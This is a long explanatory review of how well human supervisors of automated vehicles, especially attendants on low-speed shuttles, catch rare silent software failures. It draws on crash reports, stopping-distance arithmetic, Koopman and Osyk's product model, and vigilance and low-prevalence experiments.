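# How well human supervisors of automated vehicles intervene when failures are rare

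## Who supervises an automated vehicle and what an intervention takes

In an automated vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a trip. Many of these vehicles still have a human supervisor, on board or remote, whose job is to correct the vehicle when the software makes a mistake. The vehicle's safety then depends on what the supervisor can do in the few seconds available after a failure, perhaps following hours in which nothing needed correcting.

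Low-speed shuttles are small automated passenger vehicles that run on fixed routes. Their low speed gives the supervisor time to intervene, but they carry standing passengers, and the supervisor often has no driver's seat. As of 2022, every such shuttle had run with an attendant on board, according to *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022), a study of one shuttle in Fairfax County, Virginia.

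### Five kinds of supervisor

Supervisors differ mainly in what they can perceive and what they can operate.

| Supervisor | What the person perceives | What the person can operate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, in the driver's seat of a test vehicle | The road directly, and the vehicle's motion | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Attendant, on board a shuttle, often standing | The road through the windows, the vehicle's motion, the passengers, status screens | Stop button; handheld or touchscreen controller |
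| Remote monitor, watching one or more vehicles continuously | Camera video and vehicle data, with some delay | At most a stop command |
| Remote assistance agent | Video and data, usually after a vehicle has sent a request | Advice or permission; the vehicle keeps control |
| Remote driver | Video and data, with some delay | Steering, accelerator and brake over a data link |

Industry guidance is most developed for the safety driver. *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, covers selection, training and periodic re-evaluation. There was much less guidance for people supervising remotely. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) excluded remote test drivers on the grounds that too little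 was known about the practice to give even preliminary guidance.

In 2021 SAE International, the engineering body that sets the usual terms, separately defined the two remote jobs that involve acting on the vehicle, remote assistance and remote driving, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. A remote assistance agent may tell a stopped vehicle that it can pass a parked van, while a remote driver steers it past the van, which requires a fast, stable data link. The shuttle maker Navya could watch one of its Las Vegas shuttles live from a control centre in Lyon and could in principle have driven it from there. It never did, because the network delay would have made remote driving unsafe, according to *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

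Legal titles can hide these differences. German law requires a "Technical Supervisor" for highly automated vehicles on public roads, and both on-board and remote operators can generally fill the role (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024, *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*). An on-board operator can feel the shuttle fail to slow down, while a remote operator has to infer it from a screen.

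### Who has to notice a failure

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The useful distinction for supervision is who has to notice that something is wrong.

At Level 2, the software controls both steering and speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch all the time and step in unprompted. At Level 3, the software drives and the human may stop watching, but has to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software must also be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help, within the conditions it was designed for. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, a Level 3 prompt is about maintaining safety, while a Level 4 prompt is only about reaching the destination.

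A Level 4 vehicle is designed to need nobody to catch its mistakes, but a vehicle on trial may not yet perform as its designers intended. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases its levels on the design, and uses "role" to mean the role that the design assigns to a person. EasyMile advertised the Fairfax shuttle, an EZ10, as capable of Level 4 in certain conditions. The project team expected to run it at Level 2, with the attendant stepping in wherever the automation fell short, because the route they had picked to meet a real transit need had more traffic and more complicated junctions than such shuttles usually face.

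An attendant in that position must keep watch like a Level 2 driver but has no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. The label can also cause harm. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that people who mistake a supervised system for a driverless one fail to see why they must keep paying attention.

### A typical shuttle and its controls

The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center says the typical shuttle holds up to 15 people, has a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, and cruises at about 10 mph (16 km/h). Operators often run them slower still. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a vehicle with eleven seats and two standing areas that can reach 25 km/h but is capped at 18 km/h for safety. The Fairfax shuttle averaged roughly 6 to 8 mph on roads with a 25 mph limit.

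According to the NTSB, a 2017 Navya shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. It could drive itself only along a path that its operators had mapped beforehand. It checked its position and looked for obstacles with eight lidars, sensors that use laser light to measure distance, in this case up to 40 metres in ideal conditions. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres short of anything in its path. It could carry eleven seated passengers and four standing. Two emergency stop buttons were on the wall opposite the doors, one on each side of the central window. Pressing either would cut the motor, apply three kinds of brake and start the hazard lights.

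According to Navya's owner's manual (2019), anyone on board may press the stop buttons. Navya also advises passengers to hold on tight for the whole journey because the braking is so strong. The buttons can only stop the shuttle. To steer around something or back away from it, the attendant needs the handheld controller, which was in a closed storage space in the Las Vegas shuttle.

The layout of the operator's workspace varies widely. Schrank and colleagues compared three services in and around Hamburg. One had a fixed station with screens and a joystick, another had a touchscreen and a control panel hung from the operator's neck, and the third had a games-console controller, also worn round the neck. In all three, the makers had added the workspace afterwards because the vehicles were meant to run without an operator, and this made the workspaces awkward to use. One attendant complained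 of having to perform a ballet between the displays, another had to stand to see all the traffic, and a third kept brushing the emergency call button with an elbow or shoulder. The researchers interviewed only nine operators, three per service, so the study shows what can go wrong with such a workspace but provides little evidence of how common the problems are.

### From noticing to stopping

An intervention has six steps. The supervisor notices something, understands that the automation will not deal with it, decides what to do, reaches the right control and operates it. Then the vehicle has to respond.

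Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 12 mph (5.4 metres per second), the maximum in Fairfax, towards a delivery van with its tail-lift down across the lane. The shuttle's software does not detect the thin steel platform. An attendant who knows the route expects the shuttle to start slowing about 20 metres from the platform. When it doesn't, that is the first sign of a silent failure, an error that the automation neither detects nor announces.

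How long does the attendant have? Hong and colleagues report that the EZ10's automatic emergency stops averaged 0.3 g, about 2.9 metres per second squared. If the stop button brakes equally hard, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 5.4² / (2 × 2.9) ≈ 5 metres.

That leaves the supervisor 15 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, to do everything from noticing the problem to pressing the control, and any one of these steps can use up all of that time.

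The attendant may be looking at a passenger or a screen when the shuttle fails to slow, and so notice late or not at all. Understanding the failure is also hard, because for the first second a shuttle that will brake late looks exactly like one that will not brake. Displays do not always help. Operators' ratings of how clearly the system showed what it was doing averaged 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale at two of the Hamburg-area services, but 4.6 at the third.

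The attendant must then decide how to stop, and has a decent reason to hesitate because a hard stop may throw a standing passenger to the floor. The EZ10 also offers a gentle "soft stop" at 0.05 g, but from 12 mph this takes about 29 metres, so in this example it was already too late for a soft stop when the first sign appeared. An attendant who has often used the soft stop to spare passengers a jolt could easily use it here out of habit.

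An attendant standing at one end of the cabin needs a moment to reach a button on the wall near the middle. The attendant may also press the wrong control or try to steer, which on the Navya shuttle first requires switching to manual mode on the controller. The vehicle's response depends on the road too, and on ice or wet leaves, 5 metres may not be enough to stop in.

A lower speed gives the attendant much more time to intervene. At 7 mph, if the first sign that the shuttle will not brake still comes 20 metres from the obstacle, the attendant has almost 6 seconds. The real gain is smaller, because a slower shuttle would normally start braking closer to an obstacle, so the attendant would also find out later that it was not going to brake.

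Three terms from psychology describe how the early steps fail. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect less, or respond more slowly, the longer a person watches. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, typically after it has worked well for a long time. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will probably happen next. An attendant who looks up and notices the tail-lift 8 metres away still has to gain that understanding.

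### Catching an error, answering a request and living with a hard stop

Unlike the tail-lift case, much of a supervisor's routine work involves a shuttle that has already stopped, for example behind a badly parked car or at a junction where it needs permission to go. The supervisor looks around, then gives clearance or drives past the obstacle manually. The supervisor doesn't have to detect the problem unaided, because the vehicle has signalled it or is standing still, and taking a minute to respond usually causes only a delay.

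Researchers who rode along on 32 trips at the three Hamburg-area services classed only 7 to 15 percent of the events they recorded as time-critical, depending on the service. So a supervisor can have a long record of successful interventions that contains almost no evidence about silent failures. The same goes for remote assistance, the job to which robotaxi firms assign people who answer vehicles' requests. Someone may do it very well and still be no safeguard against an error that produces no request. (A takeover request in a moving vehicle falls in between: the automation announces the problem, but the clock is running.)

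Helping a stopped vehicle can be dangerous because the person may be removing a protection. In manual mode, the operator of Navya's shuttle can switch off the assistance function, which disables obstacle detection completely. Wrongly clearing a safely stopped shuttle to proceed at a junction can also send it into traffic.

A supervisor can hardly ever correct an unnecessary hard stop. On February 20, 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly at 7.1 mph and a passenger slipped from her seat to the floor. Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service, attributed the stop to a slight deviation in the steering and said that adjustments would reduce such stops but not entirely prevent them. The US road safety regulator suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020).

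An attendant could probably have done little, because a shuttle braking at 0.3 g goes from 7 mph to a standstill in about one second, and nothing outside the vehicle gave warning. The remedies that Smart Cities Dive lists are all precautions taken before a sudden stop: seat belts, signs and audio messages about such stops, and attendants who remind passengers to hold on.

Attendants can pre-empt some hard stops when they can see the trigger. In Fairfax they learned which situations tended to set off the emergency brake and made a soft stop first. Over seven months the rate of soft stops rose while the rate of emergency stops appeared to fall. This is probably good for passengers, but it makes intervention counts harder to interpret, because a rise may reflect attendants protecting people from hard braking rather than the shuttle making more dangerous errors.

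### What counts as effective

A supervisor is effective to the extent that he or she corrects dangerous failures in time and does no new harm in the process. If N is the number of dangerous failures, M the number that the supervisor does not correct in time, and H the number that the supervisor does correct in time but with an intervention that itself hurts someone, then

effectiveness = (N − M − H) / N.

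The miss probability is M / N. An attendant who faces 20 dangerous failures, misses 4 and throws a passenger to the floor while correcting another has an effectiveness of 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. The measure ignores severity, so a stop that bruises a passenger but saves a pedestrian's life counts the same as a miss. M and H are therefore worth reporting separately wherever the data allow.

N is the difficult number to determine. Vehicle logs record stops and switches to manual control, but most of those are requests for help, precautions or false alarms. A dangerous failure that the attendant caught early may look like any other stop in the log, and nobody can be sure afterwards that the shuttle would not have braked by itself. A failure that went unnoticed and hurt no one may leave no trace. The fraction also leaves out unneeded interventions, which can injure people too. A supervisor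 who pressed the stop button at the slightest doubt would score very well on M while making the shuttle unpleasant, and possibly dangerous, to ride in.

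## Models of supervision when failures are rare

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument about supervisors and rare failures. It predates automated vehicles and discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who try to eliminate unreliable human operators still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often those that involve abnormal cases. In a reliable system such cases are rare, so operators get almost no practice at handling them.

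Manual skill fades without use, especially the feel for timing and for how hard to work a control. An expert who has spent months monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over, usually when something has gone wrong and more skill than normal is needed. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is used less often. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture, which someone who has to act within seconds cannot do.

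Not all of this applies to a shuttle. Pressing a stop button takes hardly any skill, and routine work gives attendants some practice with the controller. But they rarely practise noticing, unprompted, that the shuttle is about to make a dangerous mistake.

Bainbridge was especially pessimistic about whether people would notice rare failures. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and should be left to an automatic alarm, which leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed. She observed that making operators keep a log is a weak remedy because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit may not hold on a shuttle, where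 the supervisor can watch the street and talk to passengers, although talking to passengers does not help the supervisor spot a software error.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure does damage. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down. If the damage comes within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A silent failure on a shuttle does damage within seconds, so a strict reader of Bainbridge would not rely on the attendant to catch it.

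### Failure rate times miss probability

Bainbridge did not put the problem into a formula. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, came closer to one. They treat the supervisor and the test vehicle as a single system, whose failures include the product of two rates:

harmful failures per km = automation failures per km × miss probability

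A miss here includes a late or wrong response. Like the effectiveness measure, the product does not count needless interventions that hurt someone.

If the miss probability were constant, halving the automation's failures would halve the harm. Koopman and Osyk argue that people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so harm falls only if the failure rate falls faster than the miss probability rises. The figures in this table are invented for illustration and assume that every missed failure does harm.

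| Automation failures | Share missed | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 km | 1% | One per 10,000 km |
| One per 1,000 km | 20% | One per 5,000 km |
| One per 100,000 km | 50% | One per 200,000 km |

If failures drop from one per 100 km to one per 1,000 km, but the share the supervisor misses rises from 1 to 20 percent, harm doubles. The better software makes the street safer only if the supervisor misses fewer than 10 percent of failures.

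The effect has a limit, because supervisors cannot miss more than 100 percent of failures. At one failure per 100,000 km, even a vehicle with no supervisor would cause only one harm per 100,000 km, a tenth of the rate for the worst software with the most attentive supervisor.

Koopman and Osyk divide the path from bad software to good into five regions.

| Region | How often the automation fails | What to expect of the supervisor |
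|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequently and dangerously | Should end the test; the vehicle does not belong on public roads |
| 2 | Moderately often, but the vehicle works or is harmless most of the time | Probably stays alert, because another failure is likely soon; may still respond badly or grow tired |
| 3 | Infrequently | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and the vehicle detects most of its own failures | May be fairly disengaged, but gets a warning in time |
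| 5 | Practically never | Is there in case "never" turns out to be wrong |

In region 3, the "valley of degraded supervision", failures are still common enough to matter but too rare to keep supervisors alert. An attendant who corrects the shuttle several times each morning is probably in region 2. If a software update cuts that to one correction a month, the same attendant may now be in region 3, even though the vehicle feels much safer. The benefit of region 4 depends on the vehicle signalling its failures, so it does not extend to a shuttle whose rare failures are silent.

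Koopman and Osyk show the valley with two hypothetical curves, one for a supervisor whose performance holds up fairly well as failures become rarer and one for a supervisor whose performance drops further. With the worse supervisor, the test vehicle is less safe over part of the curve than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves show that a valley is possible, but its depth and location, and whether a given shuttle service has one, have to be measured.

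Even so, Koopman and Osyk think the model implies that developers should tighten supervision as the software matures, until the vehicle on its own is about as safe as a human driver. They also say that a safety case, the structured argument that testing is safe enough, must show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately. It must also show that the vehicle fails in a pattern that a person can supervise, because without that even excellent safety drivers would not give the developer a good case.

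### Why misses might become more likely

It may be reasonable to check a reliable machine less often. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) simulates a driver who divides visual attention between the road and a search task on an in-car screen. While looking at the screen, the driver becomes less certain about the road, and looks back when doing so is worth more than continuing the search. When lane-centring assistance helps keep the car in its lane, the simulated driver tolerates more uncertainty and looks away for longer.

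The researchers tested the model on a laboratory dataset and a dataset of real driving with lane assistance, and report that it captured how glances changed in both. They do not claim that the longer glances are safe. Drivers learn how long they can usually look away safely, but what they have learned does not hold during a silent failure. The study supports the idea that people check less when automation does more, but it does not estimate the probability that people whose whole job is to watch will miss a failure.

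Economists have reached a similar conclusion by thinking about pay. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that staying fully alert for a shift costs an attendant effort worth €20, and that it raises the chance of catching a failure by 50 percentage points. If the company pays only for catches and one shift in ten contains a failure, the bonus has to be at least

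€20 / (0.1 × 0.5) = €400.

If a failure occurs in one shift out of 1,000, the reward for catching it has to be €40,000. Rewarding results is very expensive at that failure rate, so an employer would do better to check directly whether attendants are watching.

Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* likewise implies that a better algorithm can worsen the combined performance of human and algorithm, because people put in less effort. In the field experiment based on the model, 181 recruiters reviewed résumés. They did not have to respond within a few seconds, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how likely a supervisor is to miss a vehicle's failure.

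Lack of effort only partly explains why supervisors miss failures. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* warns that the word "over-reliance" can hide the different reasons people miss errors when a computer gives no alert. An attendant may look straight at an obstacle and still assume the shuttle has detected it because the shuttle is moving steadily. Telling the attendant to try harder probably would not correct that assumption.

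The miss probability can also rise without any change in the supervisor. Suppose a shuttle makes ten dangerous errors in some period. Nine are obvious, such as drifting towards a kerb, and the attendant misses 1 percent of those. One is subtle, and the attendant misses 30 percent of such errors. The expected number of misses is 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.39, or 3.9 percent of the ten. If engineers then fix all the obvious errors, the miss probability rises nearly eightfold, to 30 percent, but passengers are safer because the expected number of misses falls from 0.39 to 0.30.

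A rising miss probability is therefore not enough to show that a service has entered the valley, and a miss probability measured with one version of the software may be wrong for the next. Similarly, Strigini (2021) points out that how much safety any safety monitor adds depends on which hazardous states the main system allows.

### How much time the supervisor has

A miss happens when the takeover time is longer than the time budget. The model's miss probability therefore depends on the vehicle's speed and controls as well as on the person's attention. The distance a vehicle covers between the first sign of a failure and standstill is

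speed × takeover time + speed² / (2 × braking rate).

Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 18 km/h (5 metres per second) and a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). The shuttle brakes at 2.9 metres per second squared, the EZ10's average in emergency braking, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Each supervisor needs two seconds to notice, decide and operate the brake, although real takeover times vary a great deal with the situation.

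| Case | Takeover time | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, stop button within reach | 2 s | 10 m | 4 m | 14 m |
| Car | 2 s | 28 m | 14 m | 42 m |
| Shuttle, attendant fetches a controller | 10 s | 50 m | 4 m | 54 m |

When the button is within reach, the shuttle stops in a third of the distance the car needs. If the attendant first has to fetch a controller and takes ten seconds in all, the shuttle travels further than the car before it stops, and further than the 40-metre range of the Las Vegas shuttle's lidars.

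An attendant can stop the shuttle by pressing the button, but stopping is not always enough. A van reversing at 5 km/h from 10 metres away would reach a stationary shuttle in about seven seconds. An attendant who needs ten seconds to get the controller working could not move the shuttle out of the way in time, even if they saw the van as soon as it started to move.

The calculation also shows whether a supervisor can look away briefly and still stop in time. If the first sign of a failure comes 25 metres before an obstacle, subtracting the braking distance leaves the shuttle's attendant about 4.1 seconds to notice and respond, and the car's driver 0.8. An attendant who looks at a screen for the first two seconds and then takes two seconds to respond barely stops in time. A driver who takes two seconds to respond hits the obstacle even without looking away. Rare failures may therefore impair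 supervision less on a shuttle than on a faster vehicle, provided that the attendant is near the button. A remote monitor has less time to spare, because the video arrives late and the monitor may be busy with another vehicle.

### How many failures it takes to judge a supervisor

An operator must see an attendant catch 29 dangerous failures without a miss to claim with 95 percent confidence that the attendant misses fewer than 10 percent of such failures. If the true miss probability were 10 percent, the chance of catching n failures in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 29 (4.7 percent).

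A shuttle that has one dangerous failure per 1,000 km must drive about 29,000 km to have 29 of them. At an average of 13 km/h, this takes roughly 2,200 hours, or 280 eight-hour days. If the attendant misses even one failure, the operator needs 46 failures instead of 29 to support the same claim about the attendant's miss rate. Showing that the attendant misses fewer than 1 percent of failures requires 299 failures without a miss, or 23,000 hours of driving.

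Better software fails less often, so collecting enough failures to study takes longer. At one failure per 100,000 km, observing the same 29 failures would take about 223,000 hours, or 76 years of daily eight-hour service for one shuttle. Pooling data from many shuttles shortens the wait but mixes different attendants and routes, and the software will surely change during that time. Each update can change which failures occur and how hard they are to catch.

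All this assumes that an operator can pick the dangerous failures out of the vehicle's log. Even the trend in disengagements, the switches from automated to manual control, is easy to misread. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the rate of disengagements may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle more, even if the system has not changed. In the model, the rate of successful interventions in the log equals the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor caught. If the supervisor misses 1 percent of 100 dangerous failures, the log contains 99 interventions, and if the supervisor misses 20 percent, it contains 80. If the missed failures hurt nobody, a manager who saw the logged interventions drop from 99 to 80 could conclude that the vehicle was failing about a fifth less often, when the supervisor's miss rate had risen twentyfold.

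Staging failures would produce more cases in less time, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. More frequent failures may also keep the supervisor more alert than ordinary service would.

### The case for supervised testing

Supervised testing could still be safe enough. The technology writer Brad Templeton defends it in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, published in 2018 after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. He concedes that testing puts the public at risk, and asks how large the risk is and whether people already accept risks of that kind.

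Templeton's main comparison is with learner drivers. Society lets unskilled teenagers learn on public roads with an adult beside them, who may have a second brake pedal. He thinks the public gets more in return from automated vehicles, because when one learns something, the whole fleet improves. He admits that developers, unlike learner drivers, have billions to spend and could afford safer methods if there were any.

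He then proposes a test very close to the product formula, which is to measure how often the car needs help and how often the safety driver fails to give it, and compare the combined system with ordinary human driving. He puts the human level at around one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles and one injury crash per 2 million miles. He says Uber's cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles, while Google's project, later Waymo, once reported needing it every 80,000 miles.

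These figures show how much a safety driver's task can vary. If every missed intervention led to a police-reported crash, the Uber driver could miss no more than 13 in 500,000, or about one in 38,000, while the Waymo driver could miss 16 percent. Most missed interventions would not end in a crash, so the real requirement is looser. If only one in a hundred led to a crash, the Uber driver could miss about one in 385, which is still demanding for someone who supervises all day.

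Templeton suggests that a driver's miss rate might be one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and that tests on the road or in a simulator could establish it. The lowest of these rates would be hard to establish, because by the sample-size calculation, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failures without a miss. Counting crashes directly would also be slow. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the combined system has fewer than one crash per 500,000 miles takes about 1.5 million miles without a crash, or around 186,000 hours at a shuttle's 13 km/h.

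Templeton accepts the product in Koopman and Osyk's model, and he accepts that safety drivers become more complacent as the car improves. He also allows that there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make professionals complacent but not good enough to go unsupervised. He disagrees with Koopman and Osyk about whether developers can keep the miss probability low enough in that valley.

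The comparison with learners supports testing in region 2 but has little bearing on region 3, because a learner makes mistakes all the time, which keeps the instructor alert. Templeton himself says that safety driving is harder than instructing because it takes so long. His example of cruise control has the same limitation, since a driver who has to adjust it every few miles stays involved. He also mentions airline pilots, who do supervise very reliable automation, but he adds that they have plenty of time to fix problems except at landing.

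The two-person crew is a better argument for his position. One person watches the road while the other monitors the software, glances up often and can take over the watching for a few seconds. Having company also makes the work less dull. In the invented example above, a colleague who caught half of what the driver missed would cut the miss probability from 20 to 10 percent, which is the break-even point. On a shuttle that carries a dozen people, though, a second attendant may be too expensive.

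Templeton also assumes that the errors of the car and those of the safety driver are "reasonably independent". He suggests that they might even offset each other, because complicated traffic gives the car more trouble and makes the driver more careful. This is plausible at a busy junction but less so on a quiet street at dusk, where a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both the cameras and the driver to see, and the driver has had no warning to be careful. The product formula still holds if the miss probability is measured on the failures that the car actually has. It fails if a developer measures the driver's miss probability in a simulator with one set of failures, measures the car's failure rate on the road with another, and multiplies the two.

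## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare failures

The product formula requires a measured miss probability, and psychologists have been measuring something close to it since the 1940s. In their experiments, a person watches a display on which an event occasionally occurs, and the researchers count how often the person reports it. The early displays imitated radar screens and cockpit instruments. Since 2018, several experiments have shown the view from a partially automated car.

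### The first half-hour on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published the results of his Clock Test. A pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to report the jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

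Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement. The decline usually ends after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. An attendant 40 minutes into a shift has therefore probably already had most of the decline that time on watch alone will cause.

The size of the decline depends on the task, in ways that the National Academies review calls perplexing. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance began to decline from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch, sometimes for several hours, and found little or no decline, although performance was far from perfect throughout. A supervisor whose performance stays steady over a shift may therefore still be mediocre. Fisk and Schneider found no decline for targets that people had practised spotting over several hundred trials, until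 it took little effort, but no attendant meets that many silent failures at work.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Participants in the Clock Test do all the work themselves, whereas a vehicle's supervisor watches a machine that normally does the job. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people supervising automation, with 40 participants on a desktop flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine detected system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

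After about 20 minutes, participants monitoring a routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine changed in reliability. Some participants in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so the constancy itself seems to have mattered. A shuttle that runs the same software on a fixed route for months is probably closer to the constant condition.

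When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared and people caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability stayed constant or changed. An attendant who only watches the road has this advantage, but loses it when turning to help a passenger with a pram.

Those participants saw repeated failures, which might have kept them more alert than a real supervisor. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore gave each person only one failure in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one done alongside other work. People who did the complex task on its own caught the failure equally well early and late.

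The complex task done alone fits the 1993 result, but the simple task does not, because detection declined on it even though people had nothing else to do. Freeing attendants from other duties may therefore not be enough on a monotonous route. The realistic design produced little data, since each participant provided only one catch or one miss, and detecting a modest difference between groups takes many such participants.

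### What rarity does to detection

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, similar to baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Earlier vigilance research also found that people miss rare signals more often, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were fleeting. In a screening task, the image stays until the searcher moves on, so people can miss rare targets even when they have time to find them.

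Fleck and Mitroff disputed the explanation in 2007. They found that people often knew they had answered "no" too quickly when a target was there, and corrected themselves when given the chance. Such errors would not explain every miss outside the laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half were positive. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine screening than they did in that sitting.

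People can also miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap could come from the rare items being harder to see. If rarity explains most of it, an attendant who deals with badly parked cars every day may still be poor at noticing that a vehicle has failed to detect a tail-lift.

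Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the prevalence effect with footage of real traffic. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched dashboard-camera clips at home, each a third of a second long, and judged whether the scene would have required them to respond. The hazards included braking cars, pedestrians and animals. Each of the first four experiments had 16 participants, and the fifth had 32. The clips with hazards ended just before the filming driver visibly reacted, so participants could not use that car's braking or swerving as a cue.

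| What participants experienced | Share of clips with a hazard | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| Told after every clip whether they were right | 50% / 4% | 18% / 40% |
| No feedback after clips | 50% / 4% | 24% / 27% |
| Told only about hazards they had missed | 50% / 4% | 16% / 26% |
| Full feedback, and a chance to correct each answer | 50% / 4% | 18% / 34% |
| Full feedback, rarer hazards | 10% / 1% | 37% / 57% |

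The fourth row is evidence against applying Fleck and Mitroff's explanation to road scenes, because people who could correct their answers still missed nearly twice as many rare hazards as common ones. The last row is based on little data, since each person saw only five hazards at 1 percent.

Without feedback, the effect almost disappeared, which suggests that people start missing more hazards only after learning that they are rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues think that drivers give themselves much of this feedback by noticing when they braked unnecessarily. Attendants probably do too, because a needless stop causes a jolt, a delay and perhaps a complaint, but they may learn nothing from a silent failure that hurts nobody.

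Half of the people in the last experiment read a warning that observers often miss rare events and an instruction to look hard for them. The warning and instruction made no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the tendency to miss rare events as stubborn, and lists airport security staff among the professionals who show it.

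### Seeing less well or wanting more evidence

People who miss more hazards may have become worse at telling hazards from harmless scenes, or they may have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Take the hit rate H, the share of hazards that a person reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless scenes that the person reports as hazards. Then

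sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0. Higher sensitivity means that the person tells the two kinds of scene apart better. A higher criterion means that the person wants more evidence before reporting a hazard.

In the first road-clip experiment, z(H) fell from 0.90 to 0.25 when hazards became rare, and z(F) fell from −1.36 to −2.17. Sensitivity therefore changed little, from 2.26 to 2.42, while the criterion rose from 0.23 to 0.96. Participants could still tell hazards from ordinary scenes, but they needed much stronger evidence to report one.

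This can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose that p is the share of suspicious-looking moments in which the shuttle really is about to fail. Stopping is worthwhile if

strength of evidence > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a miss)

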